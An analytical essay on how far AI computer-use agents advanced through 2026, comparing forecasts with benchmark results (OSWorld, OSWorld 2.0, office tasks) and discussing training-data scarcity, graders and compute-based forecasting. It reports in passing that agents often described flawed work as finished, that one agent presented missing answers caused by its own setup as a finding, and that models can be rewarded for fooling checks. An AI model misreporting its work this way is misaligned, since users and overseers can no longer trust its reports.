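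| Tell the user which items it is unsure about | End of 2026 | Yes, but "somewhat tricky" to do all the time |

Douglas used "caring" to mean that someone would do some RL on interpreting the tax code. He thought one person could solve the problem in about a month. Patel complained that this was not a real prediction. His complaint was reasonable, because a forecast that applies only if someone does the work is hard to get wrong.

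The condition follows from Douglas's view of why agents were bad at computer use. He saw no fundamental difference between operating software and writing it. He thought feedback was slightly harder to arrange for computer use, and that the labs had focused mostly on programming because it was more valuable and easier to improve. If he was right, the labs had put too little effort into computer use and could supply the data once they chose to.

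Patel published his own forecast in June 2025 in the essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do the taxes for his small business as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The AI would have to handle every step, from chasing receipts to filing the form. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027 but said they would not count. He compared the computer-use agents of 2025 with GPT-2, which came four years before GPT-4.

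One author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied to Patel that their dates were not far apart. The author expected AI to surpass the best programmers in early 2028 and thought this roughly matched Patel's tax milestone.

Douglas and Patel were therefore forecasting different jobs. Douglas was answering questions about one person's taxes, while Patel had in mind about 40 hours of a manager's work for a company, so an agent could do the first job and fail at the second.

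### Short desktop tasks

*OSWorld* introduced the benchmark of desktop tasks in April 2024, with a script to check the result of each task. The best model tested at launch completed about 12% of the tasks. In July 2025 the benchmark's developers repaired faulty tasks and renamed it OSWorld-Verified, so scores from before and after that date aren't strictly comparable.

Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results. The table shows how Anthropic's models scored under the same conditions, with up to 100 steps per task and the ability to act only through the screen.

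| Model | Date of result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 41.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | August 2026 | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

Anthropic's models went from failing 59% of tasks to failing 14% in about a year. Opus and Fable are more expensive lines than Sonnet, so part of the last improvement may come from using a bigger model.

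Scores depend heavily on the settings. Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, so raising the limit to 100 improved its score almost as much as the move from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 did. The highest score on the leaderboard, 90.2%, belongs to a system that can also write code.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 75% in March 2026, above the usual human score of 72.4%, according to Future Humanism (2026). A month later Holo3, a specialised model from the much smaller developer H Company, scored 80.4%. This suggests that smaller firms could get good data for short desktop tasks, although a small firm can also train its model on a larger model's attempts.

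But the median time for a person to do one of these tasks is only about two minutes, and the tasks rarely involve more than one or two programs, so even a perfect score would not show whether an agent could do someone's taxes.

### Tasks that take an afternoon

In June 2026, the same research group, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, released a much harder benchmark. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) describes 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task, up from about 30.

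One of the tasks resembles the expense reports that Douglas was asked about. The agent has to submit a claim through an outdated company portal by following a PDF tutorial. The receipts show several amounts, and the agent must find the right one and trace the order through an email account and a bank account. Partway through, a new email changes one of the facts. The employee's details appear only in an earlier claim, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking a simulated user.

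The grader inspects the computer after the agent has finished and compares it with an average of 27 checkpoints per task. This produces two different scores. *RSIAgent* (2026), a study of agents that explore unfamiliar software, gives the formulas, where each task's score runs from 0 to 1:

partial score = 100 × sum of task scores / number of tasks

strict score = 100 × number of tasks with a score of exactly 1 / number of tasks

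An agent that earned three-quarters of the credit on every task would have a partial score of 75% and a strict score of zero. If it instead completed three-quarters of the tasks and earned no credit on the rest, both scores would be 75%.

When the benchmark came out, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Companies usually announce the partial score. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, so it should be compared with 54.8%. Comparing it with the strict score of 20.6% would wrongly suggest that success more than tripled between June and September.

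This mistake is easy to make because websites report different scores. Steel, a software company that keeps a leaderboard for the benchmark, ranks systems by partial score, while Epoch AI charts the strict score. The benchmark can therefore look three-quarters solved on Steel's site and less than half solved on Epoch AI's.

*Results on OSWorld 2.0, from Steel and Snorkel AI. A dash means that the developer gave no strict score.*

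| System | Strict | Partial | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | All tasks, run by XLANG Lab |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | All tasks, run by XLANG Lab |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | 31.4% | 68.3% | Run by Snorkel AI |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | 44.3% | 77.7% | Same effort setting, difference unexplained |
| Simular Sai | 28.3% | 73.0% | Run by its developer |
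| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Tasks and grading changed by Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 65.7% | Offline tasks only |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 70.5% | Offline tasks only |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 72.6% | Offline tasks only |

### Reading the OSWorld 2.0 scores

Even two partial scores may not be comparable. OpenAI uses only the tasks that work without internet access. *RSIAgent* counts 82 of these among the 108 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% on those and 62.7% in Snorkel AI's run, so the offline tasks may be a little easier. The benchmark's August release also changed some tasks and their grading, and Anthropic made further changes when it tested Fable 5.1.

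The two entries for Opus 5 in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* show how large such differences can be. They use the same effort setting and tool-calling method, yet their strict scores differ by 13 points, or about 14 tasks. Snorkel AI, which helped to develop the benchmark, does not explain the gap. Its account of a talk by Mengqi Yuan of XLANG Lab, also titled *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), puts Fable 5.1's strict score above 45%, several points higher than on Steel's leaderboard.

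OpenAI's own comparison of two models is better controlled because both ran on the same tasks in the same simulation. OpenAI reports that from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, the partial score rose by 6.9 points and the time per task fell from about 75 minutes to 40. Astra can therefore work through a typical task in less than half the time a skilled person needs, but OpenAI has not said how many tasks Astra completes in full.

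Astra's strict score can't be worked out from its partial score. Systems with partial scores between 68% and 73% have strict scores between 28% and 39%. Astra's strict score could plausibly be anywhere in that range, or outside it, since Astra was tested on a different set of tasks.

Among the models with both scores, strict success has clearly risen. Even on the lower entry, Opus 5 completed half as many tasks again as Opus 4.8. It also got further on the tasks that it didn't complete:

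average credit on unfinished tasks = (partial − strict) / (100 − strict)

This gives 43% for Opus 4.8 and 54% for the lower Opus 5 entry. Work that earns half the credit may be of very little use, because the user has to find out which half is wrong before sending it to anyone.

In late November, Steel listed no scores for the newest models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and the two that OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes as better at computer use.

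According to *OSWorld 2.0*, the agents tested in June failed by forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived while they were working, guessing when they should have asked, and submitting work without checking it. They rarely had trouble operating the software or writing code. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Yuan gives the example of an agent that reads a number early on and forgets it by step 300.

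Patel had worried that models would be unfamiliar with the basic actions of computer use, but by mid-2026 these actions caused few of the failures. More recordings of people clicking through menus would probably do little to help an agent that forgets a number, though training on long tasks might.

### Office work in a browser

*Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) provides further evidence that agents have learned to operate software. In December 2026, Artificial Analysis gave agents 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agents received only screenshots and could act only through the browser, mostly by clicking, scrolling and typing. A program checked the saved files item by item and gave partial credit.

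GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98% on a set of 52 tasks. Most of the points they lost came from two tasks that required following a drawn line, and each scored at least 99.6% on the other 50. Terra, Opus and three other models lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Artificial Analysis had meant to publish a benchmark, but it could not find fair ways to make the tasks hard enough to separate the best models.

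This is a partial score, so it should be compared with the 70% to 78% on OSWorld 2.0 rather than the strict scores. The tasks are also much shorter than those in OSWorld 2.0. Astra takes about a minute and a half to generate its output for one, compared with roughly 40 minutes. Excel and Word are also among the most written-about programs, so results on them are a poor guide to how well an agent would handle software it has hardly encountered.

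Agents often didn't report their mistakes. In 349 out of 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent ended by describing the work as done without mentioning any limitation. That count includes attempts by weaker models, and the best models lose few points. Even so, someone who delegates a tax return needs to know if the agent couldn't read one of the figures.

Running code may be a better way to do this work than controlling a screen. When Artificial Analysis replaced the browser with tools for running code, the top models scored 2 to 3 points higher, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. A developer short of screen recordings can sometimes avoid screen control, although many company systems can't be used any other way.

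### How the forecasts turned out

Douglas's forecast for May 2026 was broadly right. Nobody has published a test of his exact Photoshop and flight-booking tasks, but OSWorld-Verified includes tasks in a web browser and in GIMP, an image editor similar to Photoshop. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 83.5% of its tasks by June. "Totally" was too strong if he meant that an agent would succeed every time, because Opus 4.8 failed about one in six of these short tasks.

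The forecast about expense reports has probably come true for simple ones. An agent that makes almost no mistakes in Excel can copy the total from a clear receipt into a form. But agents can't be called reliable at expense claims like the one in OSWorld 2.0, because the best published strict scores on that benchmark are around 45%, meaning that even the best agents complete fewer than half of the tasks.

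The tax forecast is harder to judge because it was conditional. People clearly did care about taxes. OpenAI included "Filling in a Form 1040", the main American income tax return, among its demonstrations of Astra. Neowin's *Perplexity Computer can now draft IRS returns and audit tax professionals* describes a consumer agent that drafts a federal return on the official forms and can review one that a professional has prepared. Its makers built the tax features with Agent Skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent loads when it needs them, so they may not have needed the extra RL that Douglas had in mind.

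Neither example shows an agent reliably doing the whole job. Filling in the form comes after most of the work of finding and sorting the expenses, and a demonstration doesn't show how often the agent succeeds. With less than a month of 2026 left, no published test supports the forecast as Patel summarised it. Douglas's own version is conditional and too loosely worded to be clearly wrong.

He was too optimistic about agents recognising what they don't know. Guessing instead of asking was among the main failures in OSWorld 2.0, and agents in the office test usually reported flawed work as finished. OpenAI says that Astra is better than earlier models at asking a question when the answer could change the result, which may well be true.

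Patel's forecast isn't due yet, and because he gave even odds, a single outcome could not prove it wrong. He was right to say in advance that demonstrations wouldn't count, since the Form 1040 example is the kind he expected. The job he described is about 25 times as long as the median task in OSWorld 2.0, and when that benchmark launched, agents completed almost none of its longest tasks. But agents have improved quickly since he wrote, and nothing in the record suggests that 2028 was too early.

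His comparison with GPT-2 looks less apt. GPT-2 had little practical use, whereas the agents of late 2026 can do short office tasks almost perfectly and complete some afternoon-long tasks. If the lack of a large collection of recordings had been as serious as the comparison with GPT-4 and the text of 1980 implied, agents should not have come this far in a year and a half.

### Why fast progress doesn't prove that data were plentiful

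The labs achieved this after adding to the data they had in mid-2025. They bought copies of websites, paid experts to write tasks, and had models generate many more. Compute grew at the same time. Because labs spent heavily on both, the record doesn't show how fast agents would have improved with the new compute and only the old data.

We would expect fast progress if data had never been scarce, but also if it had been very scarce and the labs had paid to fix the shortage. Telling these cases apart would require training the same model with and without the extra computer-use data, and the leading labs have published no such comparison.

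The labs' actions suggest that data still matter to them. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Advancing computer use with Ironclad* that it was working with Ironclad, which makes contract management software, to turn contracting workflows into tasks for training and testing its models. Ironclad is the first of a small number of software companies OpenAI plans to work with in this way. A lab would have less reason to do this if it could get the same skill from general training, though its partners may also be valuable as customers and for testing.

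Computer use has also lagged behind programming. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon for software tasks at about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error. Four months later, a newer Claude model could complete only a fifth of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, most of which take a person an hour or two. A shortage of data would produce such a gap, but so would labs working on programming first, which is Douglas's explanation. Some of the gap also comes from differences between the tests, because an agent must pass every checkpoint for a strict success in OSWorld 2.0, and METR's tasks have clearer instructions.

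Later scores on OSWorld 2.0 may also overstate general skill. XLANG Lab released the tasks, the code for all 31 of its imitation websites, and records of agents' attempts, so a developer could build thousands of similar tasks on the same sites. There is no evidence that any leading lab did so. If one did, its agent's score would show what an agent can learn from plentiful data for those sites, rather than how well it works without such data.

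The benchmark's developers ran into a shortage themselves. They found that companies rarely publish complete workflows, because these involve private data and specialised tools, and that most public material is introductory tutorials or isolated problems. When they asked a language model for task ideas, it proposed tasks with unrealistic files, unrelated steps and openings for reward hacking. Interviews with professionals gave better ideas but cost too much to do in large numbers. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of the tasks, after learning each field from tutorials, manuals and practice with the software.

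As a result, the tasks come mostly from work that an outsider can learn about. Yuan said that OSWorld 2.0 leaves out the expert software used in medicine, law and finance, and that nobody yet knows whether such work requires different abilities or just more of the same ones.

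## Finding the work that still lacks training data

AI labs that build training tasks have the same trouble as benchmark developers in covering expert work that outsiders can't easily learn. But a whole profession is too broad a place to look for a shortage. An accountant might spend the morning copying figures between spreadsheets, which agents do almost perfectly, and the afternoon advising a family on whether to sell its business, for which there may be no training data at all. Three questions about a single piece of work are more useful:

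1. Can someone grade the result cheaply?
2. Does the outcome appear within days?
3. Is the necessary knowledge written down anywhere outside one firm?

RL needs scores for thousands of attempts, so training soon becomes unaffordable if each attempt is expensive to grade. If an outcome takes a year to appear, a lab can collect few results, and the model that produced them will be out of date by then. Knowledge that exists only inside one firm won't be in a model's pretraining text or in tasks that a lab builds with other firms.

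### A bug, a client report and a product launch

| Job | Grading | Time to the outcome | Knowledge outside the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a bug | Automatic tests, almost free | Minutes | Most of it, except the firm's own conventions |
| Prepare a client report | An expert's time | Days or weeks | Methods are public, the client's history is not |
| Run a product launch | Sales are easy to count but hard to interpret | Months | Very little |

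Even bug fixing, which does well on all three questions, can depend on a firm's own rules. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test on private code from real companies, with tasks such as correcting bills and calculating taxes. The best agent, running Claude Fable 5.1, resolved 38.8% of its attempts. The benchmark is the vendor's own and has only ten tasks. Its 640 attempts cover eight combinations of model and software, so the best score represents about 31 successes out of 80. Unfamiliar conventions may explain many of the failures, but some of the changes also involved several connected services, which would be difficult at any company.

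Grading a client report requires someone who knows the subject. If an expert charges $100 an hour and takes half an hour per report, grading 61,000 attempts, the number in the spreadsheet experiment, would cost about $3.1 million. Renting the chips for that experiment would cost a few hundred dollars at the $2 an hour assumed earlier.

Tax work is similar, since the law is public but only someone who knows it can judge a difficult return. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives agents 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files and tests whether they notice issues the client overlooked. Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest score, passing 10.8% of its attempts, and GPT-6 Astra passed 4.8%. Surge AI sells training data, so it benefits when agents look undertrained. The pass mark is also very high, at 95% of the credit. If an assignment had 40 equal criteria and an agent met each one 90% of the time, independently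 of the others, it would pass only 22% of its attempts. These agents may therefore know a lot of tax law but still make too many mistakes for their work to be safe to file.

Product launches are much harder to learn from. If one way of running a launch succeeds half the time and another succeeds 60% of the time, a company would have to try each about 400 times to show that the second is better by the usual statistical standards. No company launches that many similar products, and what it learns about its customers mostly stays in its emails and meetings. Parts of the job are easy to grade, such as whether the product page works and shows the right prices, but there is a shortage of data on decisions such as whom to sell to and when.

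The questions leave out how long a task takes a person because, outside programming, that is a poor guide to whether agents can do it. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, agents were no less successful on projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game by playing it, both of which professionals can do quickly.

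### Epoch AI's trial of six models

In November, Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its own work, as Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of general ability.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round in October that shows what such agents get wrong. It had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Six models each received a workspace, a Google account, and about as much context as a new employee would get. They had one attempt at each task and no human help.

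In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average score of 65%. The graders used the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch AI could hand the task over. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected it or sent it back on every task. Hong and colleagues caution that agents may have met the easier criteria first, so the remaining 35% could take more than a third of the effort.

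Agents can meet the standard on simpler work. The researchers dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that work. Still, 11 tasks from one research organisation can't show how agents would do in a hospital or a law firm.

### Which failures more data would cure

Some of these failures look fixable with training. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models. A lab could plant faults like this in thousands of working experiments and reward an agent for finding them. Grading would be easy because the lab would know where each fault was. The agent might learn to find only the kinds of fault the lab had thought of, but that would still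 be useful.

More examples probably wouldn't have fixed the trial's bad chart. Fable 5.1 had plenty of Epoch AI's charts to copy from and still produced a cluttered graph, whereas a designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. If the model can't identify what those charts have in common, another thousand would help little. Training it to work out a house style, using charts from hundreds of organisations, might help more. This would be more expensive than training it to find faults, because designers would have to judge many of the results.

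The models also suggested promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. How hard it is to collect training data for this skill depends on the field. An experiment on a small language model may give a result within hours, so a lab can run thousands. A field experiment on teaching methods might take a year, and a disappointing result wouldn't show whether the idea or the experiment's design was at fault.

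Mantell and Stewart add that models with publicly available weights struggled even on the well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, that the leading closed models handled best. Some labs have evidently found ways to teach these skills, so the data can't be impossible to make. Developers of the weaker models may lack the data, compute or expertise to do the same.

As agents improve, their faults may become harder to turn into training tasks. Mollick (2026) finds in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the model's remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. Users need to be able to say what is wrong with a piece of work before they can write a grader for it.

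People often improve such work using colleagues' comments, but comments have helped models much less. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how a researcher, Anson Ho, asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write a newsletter article and gave it about 40 comments over two rounds. Claude added the missing graphs and links, but new problems appeared, and Ho would have preferred to start again. Ho thought poor data analysis and a lack of context about his preferences held Claude back more than its prose did. This was in February, and current models are considerably stronger.

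### Patel's case for learning on the job

Patel thinks models' inability to learn from such comments matters more than any particular gap in the data. His June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast compares instructing a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next student written notes. When Patel rewrote one of a model's paragraphs, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved, but the improvement was gone by the next session. His human editors kept getting better without anyone building an RL environment for each part of their job.

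In December 2025, Patel turned this into an argument against training models on skills one at a time. He wrote that most of this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AI that can do most jobs is not close. He described a dinner at which a biologist talked about examining slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, and an AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel objected that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and has many other small tasks of its own, so someone would have to repeat the training for every task in every laboratory.

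Rough numbers support Patel on the macrophages. Suppose the training takes 100 tasks at $200 each, or $20,000, and saves half an hour a week for a biologist who earns $60 an hour. That saves $1,560 a year, so the training would take almost 13 years to pay for itself. But if 10,000 laboratories could use the same model, the training would cost each of them $2. Patel accepts that building in skills with common tools such as browsers makes sense. His two alternatives therefore leave out a likely third, in which AI labs build in the skills that many employers share and models learn the rest slowly or badly. Training a model for common work can pay off even if better learning makes that training unnecessary a few years later.

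Patel repeated in November 2026 that models are less productive because they lack certain learning abilities, but he had changed his mind about how they might acquire them. In 2025 he found it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn would discover how to build that ability. By the time he wrote his November essay on mathematics, he expected AI to automate AI research because so many of the field's results are easy to measure. If he is right, labs could train models to do AI research, for which graders are plentiful, and those models might find a way to learn the other skills.

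Cindy Wu objected that choosing a good measure takes most of the work, and that it requires the data and environments that Patel treats as a detail. Patel answered that good measures already exist, such as how quickly a model masters a video game it has never seen. That is a sensible measure of learning speed, but a model can learn much more easily from a clear loss in a game than from an editor's remark that a paragraph feels flat.

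### Greenblatt's reply

Greenblatt agreed with much of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay but replied that RL could work much as human learning does. On this view, people learn at work mainly by finding out whether something went well or badly, either from a colleague or by judging the result themselves, and then adjusting. A model could do RL on the same two signals. Greenblatt said this works less well for models because they are less reliable at checking their own work, especially when training rewards them for fooling the check, and because they learn less from each example. Greenblatt regarded both as differences of degree and said that both were shrinking.

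A manager who reviews one piece of work each working day provides about 250 scores a year. At that rate, collecting as many scores as the spreadsheet experiment used would take 244 years. To make similar progress within a year, a model would have to learn about 244 times as much from each review.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether AI agents could invent a technique as good as Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method the agents had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best attempt achieved 15% of the method's gains, so the route that Patel now expects was not yet available in October. In a separate test, agents spent six days on research projects and struggled to use reviewers' comments, according to Research & Development World.

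Greenblatt also doubted that learning on the job was usually the main obstacle. In mid-2025, programming agents did worse than a person with three hours to spend, mostly because they were bad at working as agents or got confused. For Patel's podcast tasks, Greenblatt thought that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would probably be enough, and that a model could run the training itself. Nobody had yet built an easy-to-use product for this. If such a product let a model write the biologist's 100 tasks for $1 each, the tasks would pay for themselves in under four weeks, excluding the cost of compute.

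Greenblatt's account seems possible, and it explains why a shortage of firm-specific data might be temporary. But in the tests published so far, agents have used feedback poorly, so firms still have good reason to want models that already have the skills.

### Scoring guides and model graders

Labs can pay experts to turn their judgement into a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader can apply one by one. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* describes this process for Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark. Professionals write each task and its rubric from scratch, and many of the files supplied with the task are irrelevant. About 90% of the answers are text. Reviewers check the tasks several times. Language models help make the tasks harder, which may also make them less like ordinary work.

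Rubrics can support training, since Mercor's gains came from RL on about 1,900 expert tasks graded with them. They work best when the expert can list in advance what a good answer contains. A lawyer can require a memo to mention a particular deadline, but it is harder to write a criterion that penalizes advice that is correct but would annoy the client.

An answer can also meet every criterion and still be unusable. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* describes a legal benchmark, built with the legal AI company Harvey, that has 120 private tasks from 24 areas of practice. Three judges assess each document criterion by criterion, but a document gets no credit if it contains even one important invented fact. Using three judges helps if they make different mistakes. If each were right 90% of the time, independently, the majority would be right 97% of the time. Three copies of one model would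 make many of the same mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

The Center for AI Safety has measured how badly a model grader can fail on work without a simple answer. In the Remote Labor Index, people decide whether a client would accept an agent's work as at least equal to a professional's. The best acceptance rate has risen from 2.5% at launch to 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, so progress has been fast even in work that is hard to grade. The researchers built an automated judge to replace the human graders, adjusted it until it matched their verdicts on earlier models, and then tested it on two newer ones.

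| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Minimum share of the judge's passes that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 56% |

The last column follows from the other two if the human verdicts are correct. Even if the judge passed every good project, most of the projects it passed were bad. RL with this judge would mainly reward work that clients would refuse.

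In one of GPT-5.5's projects, for example, the client wanted a realistic picture of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. To catch this, a judge has to open the model file in the right program and look around, which is the kind of computer use that is difficult for agents. As agents get better at using computers, they should therefore also get better at grading.

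The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for tracking progress and perhaps for RL, which compares attempts with one another. But telling a strong model from a weak one is easier than choosing the best of 16 attempts by the same model. The researchers also improved the results by having a second agent criticise each piece of work until the first agent had fixed the problems. This gives some support to Greenblatt's idea of self-checking, although the criticism changes only the project being checked, not the model.

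Some office work can be graded without a judge. Zapier, which connects business programs to each other, tests agents with 47 tools in areas such as sales, finance and human resources. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* explains that a program compares the final state of the records with fixed criteria. A lab could train on tasks like these cheaply, but they cover only work that leaves a definite record. For example, the program can check that a customer's address changed, but not whether the apology sent with it was good.

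### Records from deployed agents

Logs from agents already in use could supply tasks that test designers wouldn't think of. They contain real requests, the files people keep, and users' corrections. There could also be a huge number of them. Zapier's *Introducing AutomationBench* reports that Zapier handles more than 2 billion AI tasks a month for 3.7 million companies, and that it uses patterns in that work to design the benchmark's tests.

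DeepSeek trains on tasks rebuilt from sessions that its employees and partners choose to share. A model can attempt each task thousands of times, so one failure can yield far more training data than a single example. But DeepSeek has not measured the effect of these sessions separately from that of its other synthetic tasks.

Pooling logs would also make feedback less scarce. If 10,000 agents each received one review a day, within a week they would collect as many scores as the spreadsheet experiment did. An *AI 2027* co-author, replying to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, imagined labs retraining their models on such data every week and eventually every day. Patel expects diminishing returns, because the first thousand AI consultants will learn much more than the next thousand. He is probably right about common situations, but a thousand jobs have only about a 10% chance of including a problem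 that comes up once in 10,000 jobs. Large fleets would therefore keep finding useful cases for some time.

Users are unreliable graders, however. Suppose an agent does 80% of its jobs correctly and users notice half of the mistakes. If the lab treats every job without a complaint as a success, about 11% of the jobs it counts as successes will be wrong. These will be the mistakes hardest to see, and training on them would teach the agent to make more like them.

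Customers may not allow any of this. A law firm's sessions contain its clients' secrets, and a manufacturer has little reason to help train an agent that its competitors will also use. Permission from one company may not be enough if the records are stored in another's software, as Slack's restrictions on its customers' messages showed. The EU's data protection law also limits how far a company can reuse personal data for purposes other than the original one. A hospital that lets an agent correct patients' bills can't assume it may pass the records on for training.

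A firm could instead keep its logs and train a private copy of the model on them. This would avoid most of customers' objections and teach the model the firm's own procedures. But the private copy would learn only from that firm's reviews, perhaps a few hundred a year for each job, which is far too few for current RL methods.

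## Turning the findings into a forecast

Gaps in training data matter to a forecaster only if they delay AI progress, and the delay could be a week or many years. To compare these delays, forecasters often measure progress in effective compute, which counts both how much computing a developer does and how efficiently its methods and data turn that computing into ability. A developer that can train an equally good model with half the computing has doubled its effective compute.

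### From lost compute to months of delay

Greenblatt wrote in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* that a fourfold gain in effective compute is worth only around half a year of progress. At that rate, a normal year brings a sixteenfold gain, or four doublings. If a shortage of data wastes some effective compute, the delay is the time the trend needs to make up the loss:

delay in years = log(1 / share of effective compute left) / log(16)

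Suppose bad or missing tasks waste half of a lab's effective compute once. With effective compute doubling every three months, the lab falls three months behind and then improves as fast as before. But if the shortage wastes a further half every year, the lab gains only three doublings a year instead of four. Progress then slows by a quarter, and agents take four years to reach a skill they would have reached in three.

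*Illustration: the effect of a data shortage at Greenblatt's rate. The shares lost are assumptions, not measurements.*

| Effective compute lost | Delay if lost once | Pace if the same share is lost again every year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 week | 98% of the trend |
| 20% | 1 month | 92% |
| 50% | 3 months | 75% |
| 75% | 6 months | 50% |
| 90% | 10 months | 17% |

The first row gives a rough idea of how much expensive data would delay a lab. Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI would spend about $30 billion in 2025 and Anthropic about $6 billion, and thought it reasonable to spend 5% of such budgets on environments. If a lab took that money from its compute budget, it would fall a week or two behind a rival that got the same environments free. High prices alone therefore barely change a forecast, and a long delay requires a shortage that money can't quickly fix.

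The share of progress lost is hard to estimate because nobody has measured the elasticity. If it is 0.5, as assumed earlier, quadrupling compute without new data raises useful input only 1.6-fold, which is worth two months of progress instead of six. The rate also describes AI progress as a whole, and agents could fall years behind at running product launches while their programming doesn't slow at all.

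### Greenblatt's case for staying on trend

In 2025 some people expected AI progress to speed up suddenly once labs had good RL environments. They argued that labs had scaled up RL compute but trained on crude tasks because they couldn't find enough decent ones in time.

Greenblatt replied that labs had been getting better environments all along, and that these accounted for a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025. On this view, a steady trend in AI is the sum of many hard-won advances, and the people working on each one think it is big enough to break the trend. Further improvements in environments would help keep progress on trend, and progress would slow without advances of this kind.

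The same reasoning applies to the cost of data. Labs made the progress of 2024 and 2025 while good environments were already scarce, so the trend already reflects any slowdown the scarcity caused. A forecaster who expects slower progress needs a reason to think the shortage will get worse, for example because the cost of making tasks will grow faster than budgets.

One objection Greenblatt considered was that labs had only just begun to take environments seriously, so the benefits were still to come. He answered that the extra effort would have to come from other work that was nearly as useful, and that labs had always moved people and money this way. Progress would rise above the trend if environments turned out to be a much better use of resources than everything else, but he saw little public evidence that they were.

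Another objection was that labs were botching their largest training runs and would progress faster once they stopped making these mistakes. Greenblatt expected the mistakes to continue, because labs move to larger runs and new computer clusters before they have mastered the old ones. He also thought that fixing the problems should be worth at most a fourfold gain, or half a year, because a lab struggling with a huge run could train at a quarter of the scale until it solved them.

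Others pointed to OpenAI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, which they credited to a new way of checking answers. Greenblatt guessed that the method would advance programming agents by less than three months. Google DeepMind did similarly well, probably without it.

He did allow for rare breaks in the trend, and counted perhaps two in about 20 years: large-scale deep learning and pretraining on text to predict what comes next. At one per decade, the chance of another within three years is about one in four. The weakness of his argument is that it would have sounded just as convincing shortly before either break.

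### Why progress beat the trend in 2026

Greenblatt extrapolated that by about September 2028, agents would complete half of self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. According to Cotra, the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. But METR's November update found that the best models could complete tasks that take about a working week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a working month by the middle of 2027, more than a year before Greenblatt's date.

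Progress inside one lab has also sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. The assessment drew on 11 weeks of work with internal records and about 15 interviews. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, puts the range at about 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, and notes that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

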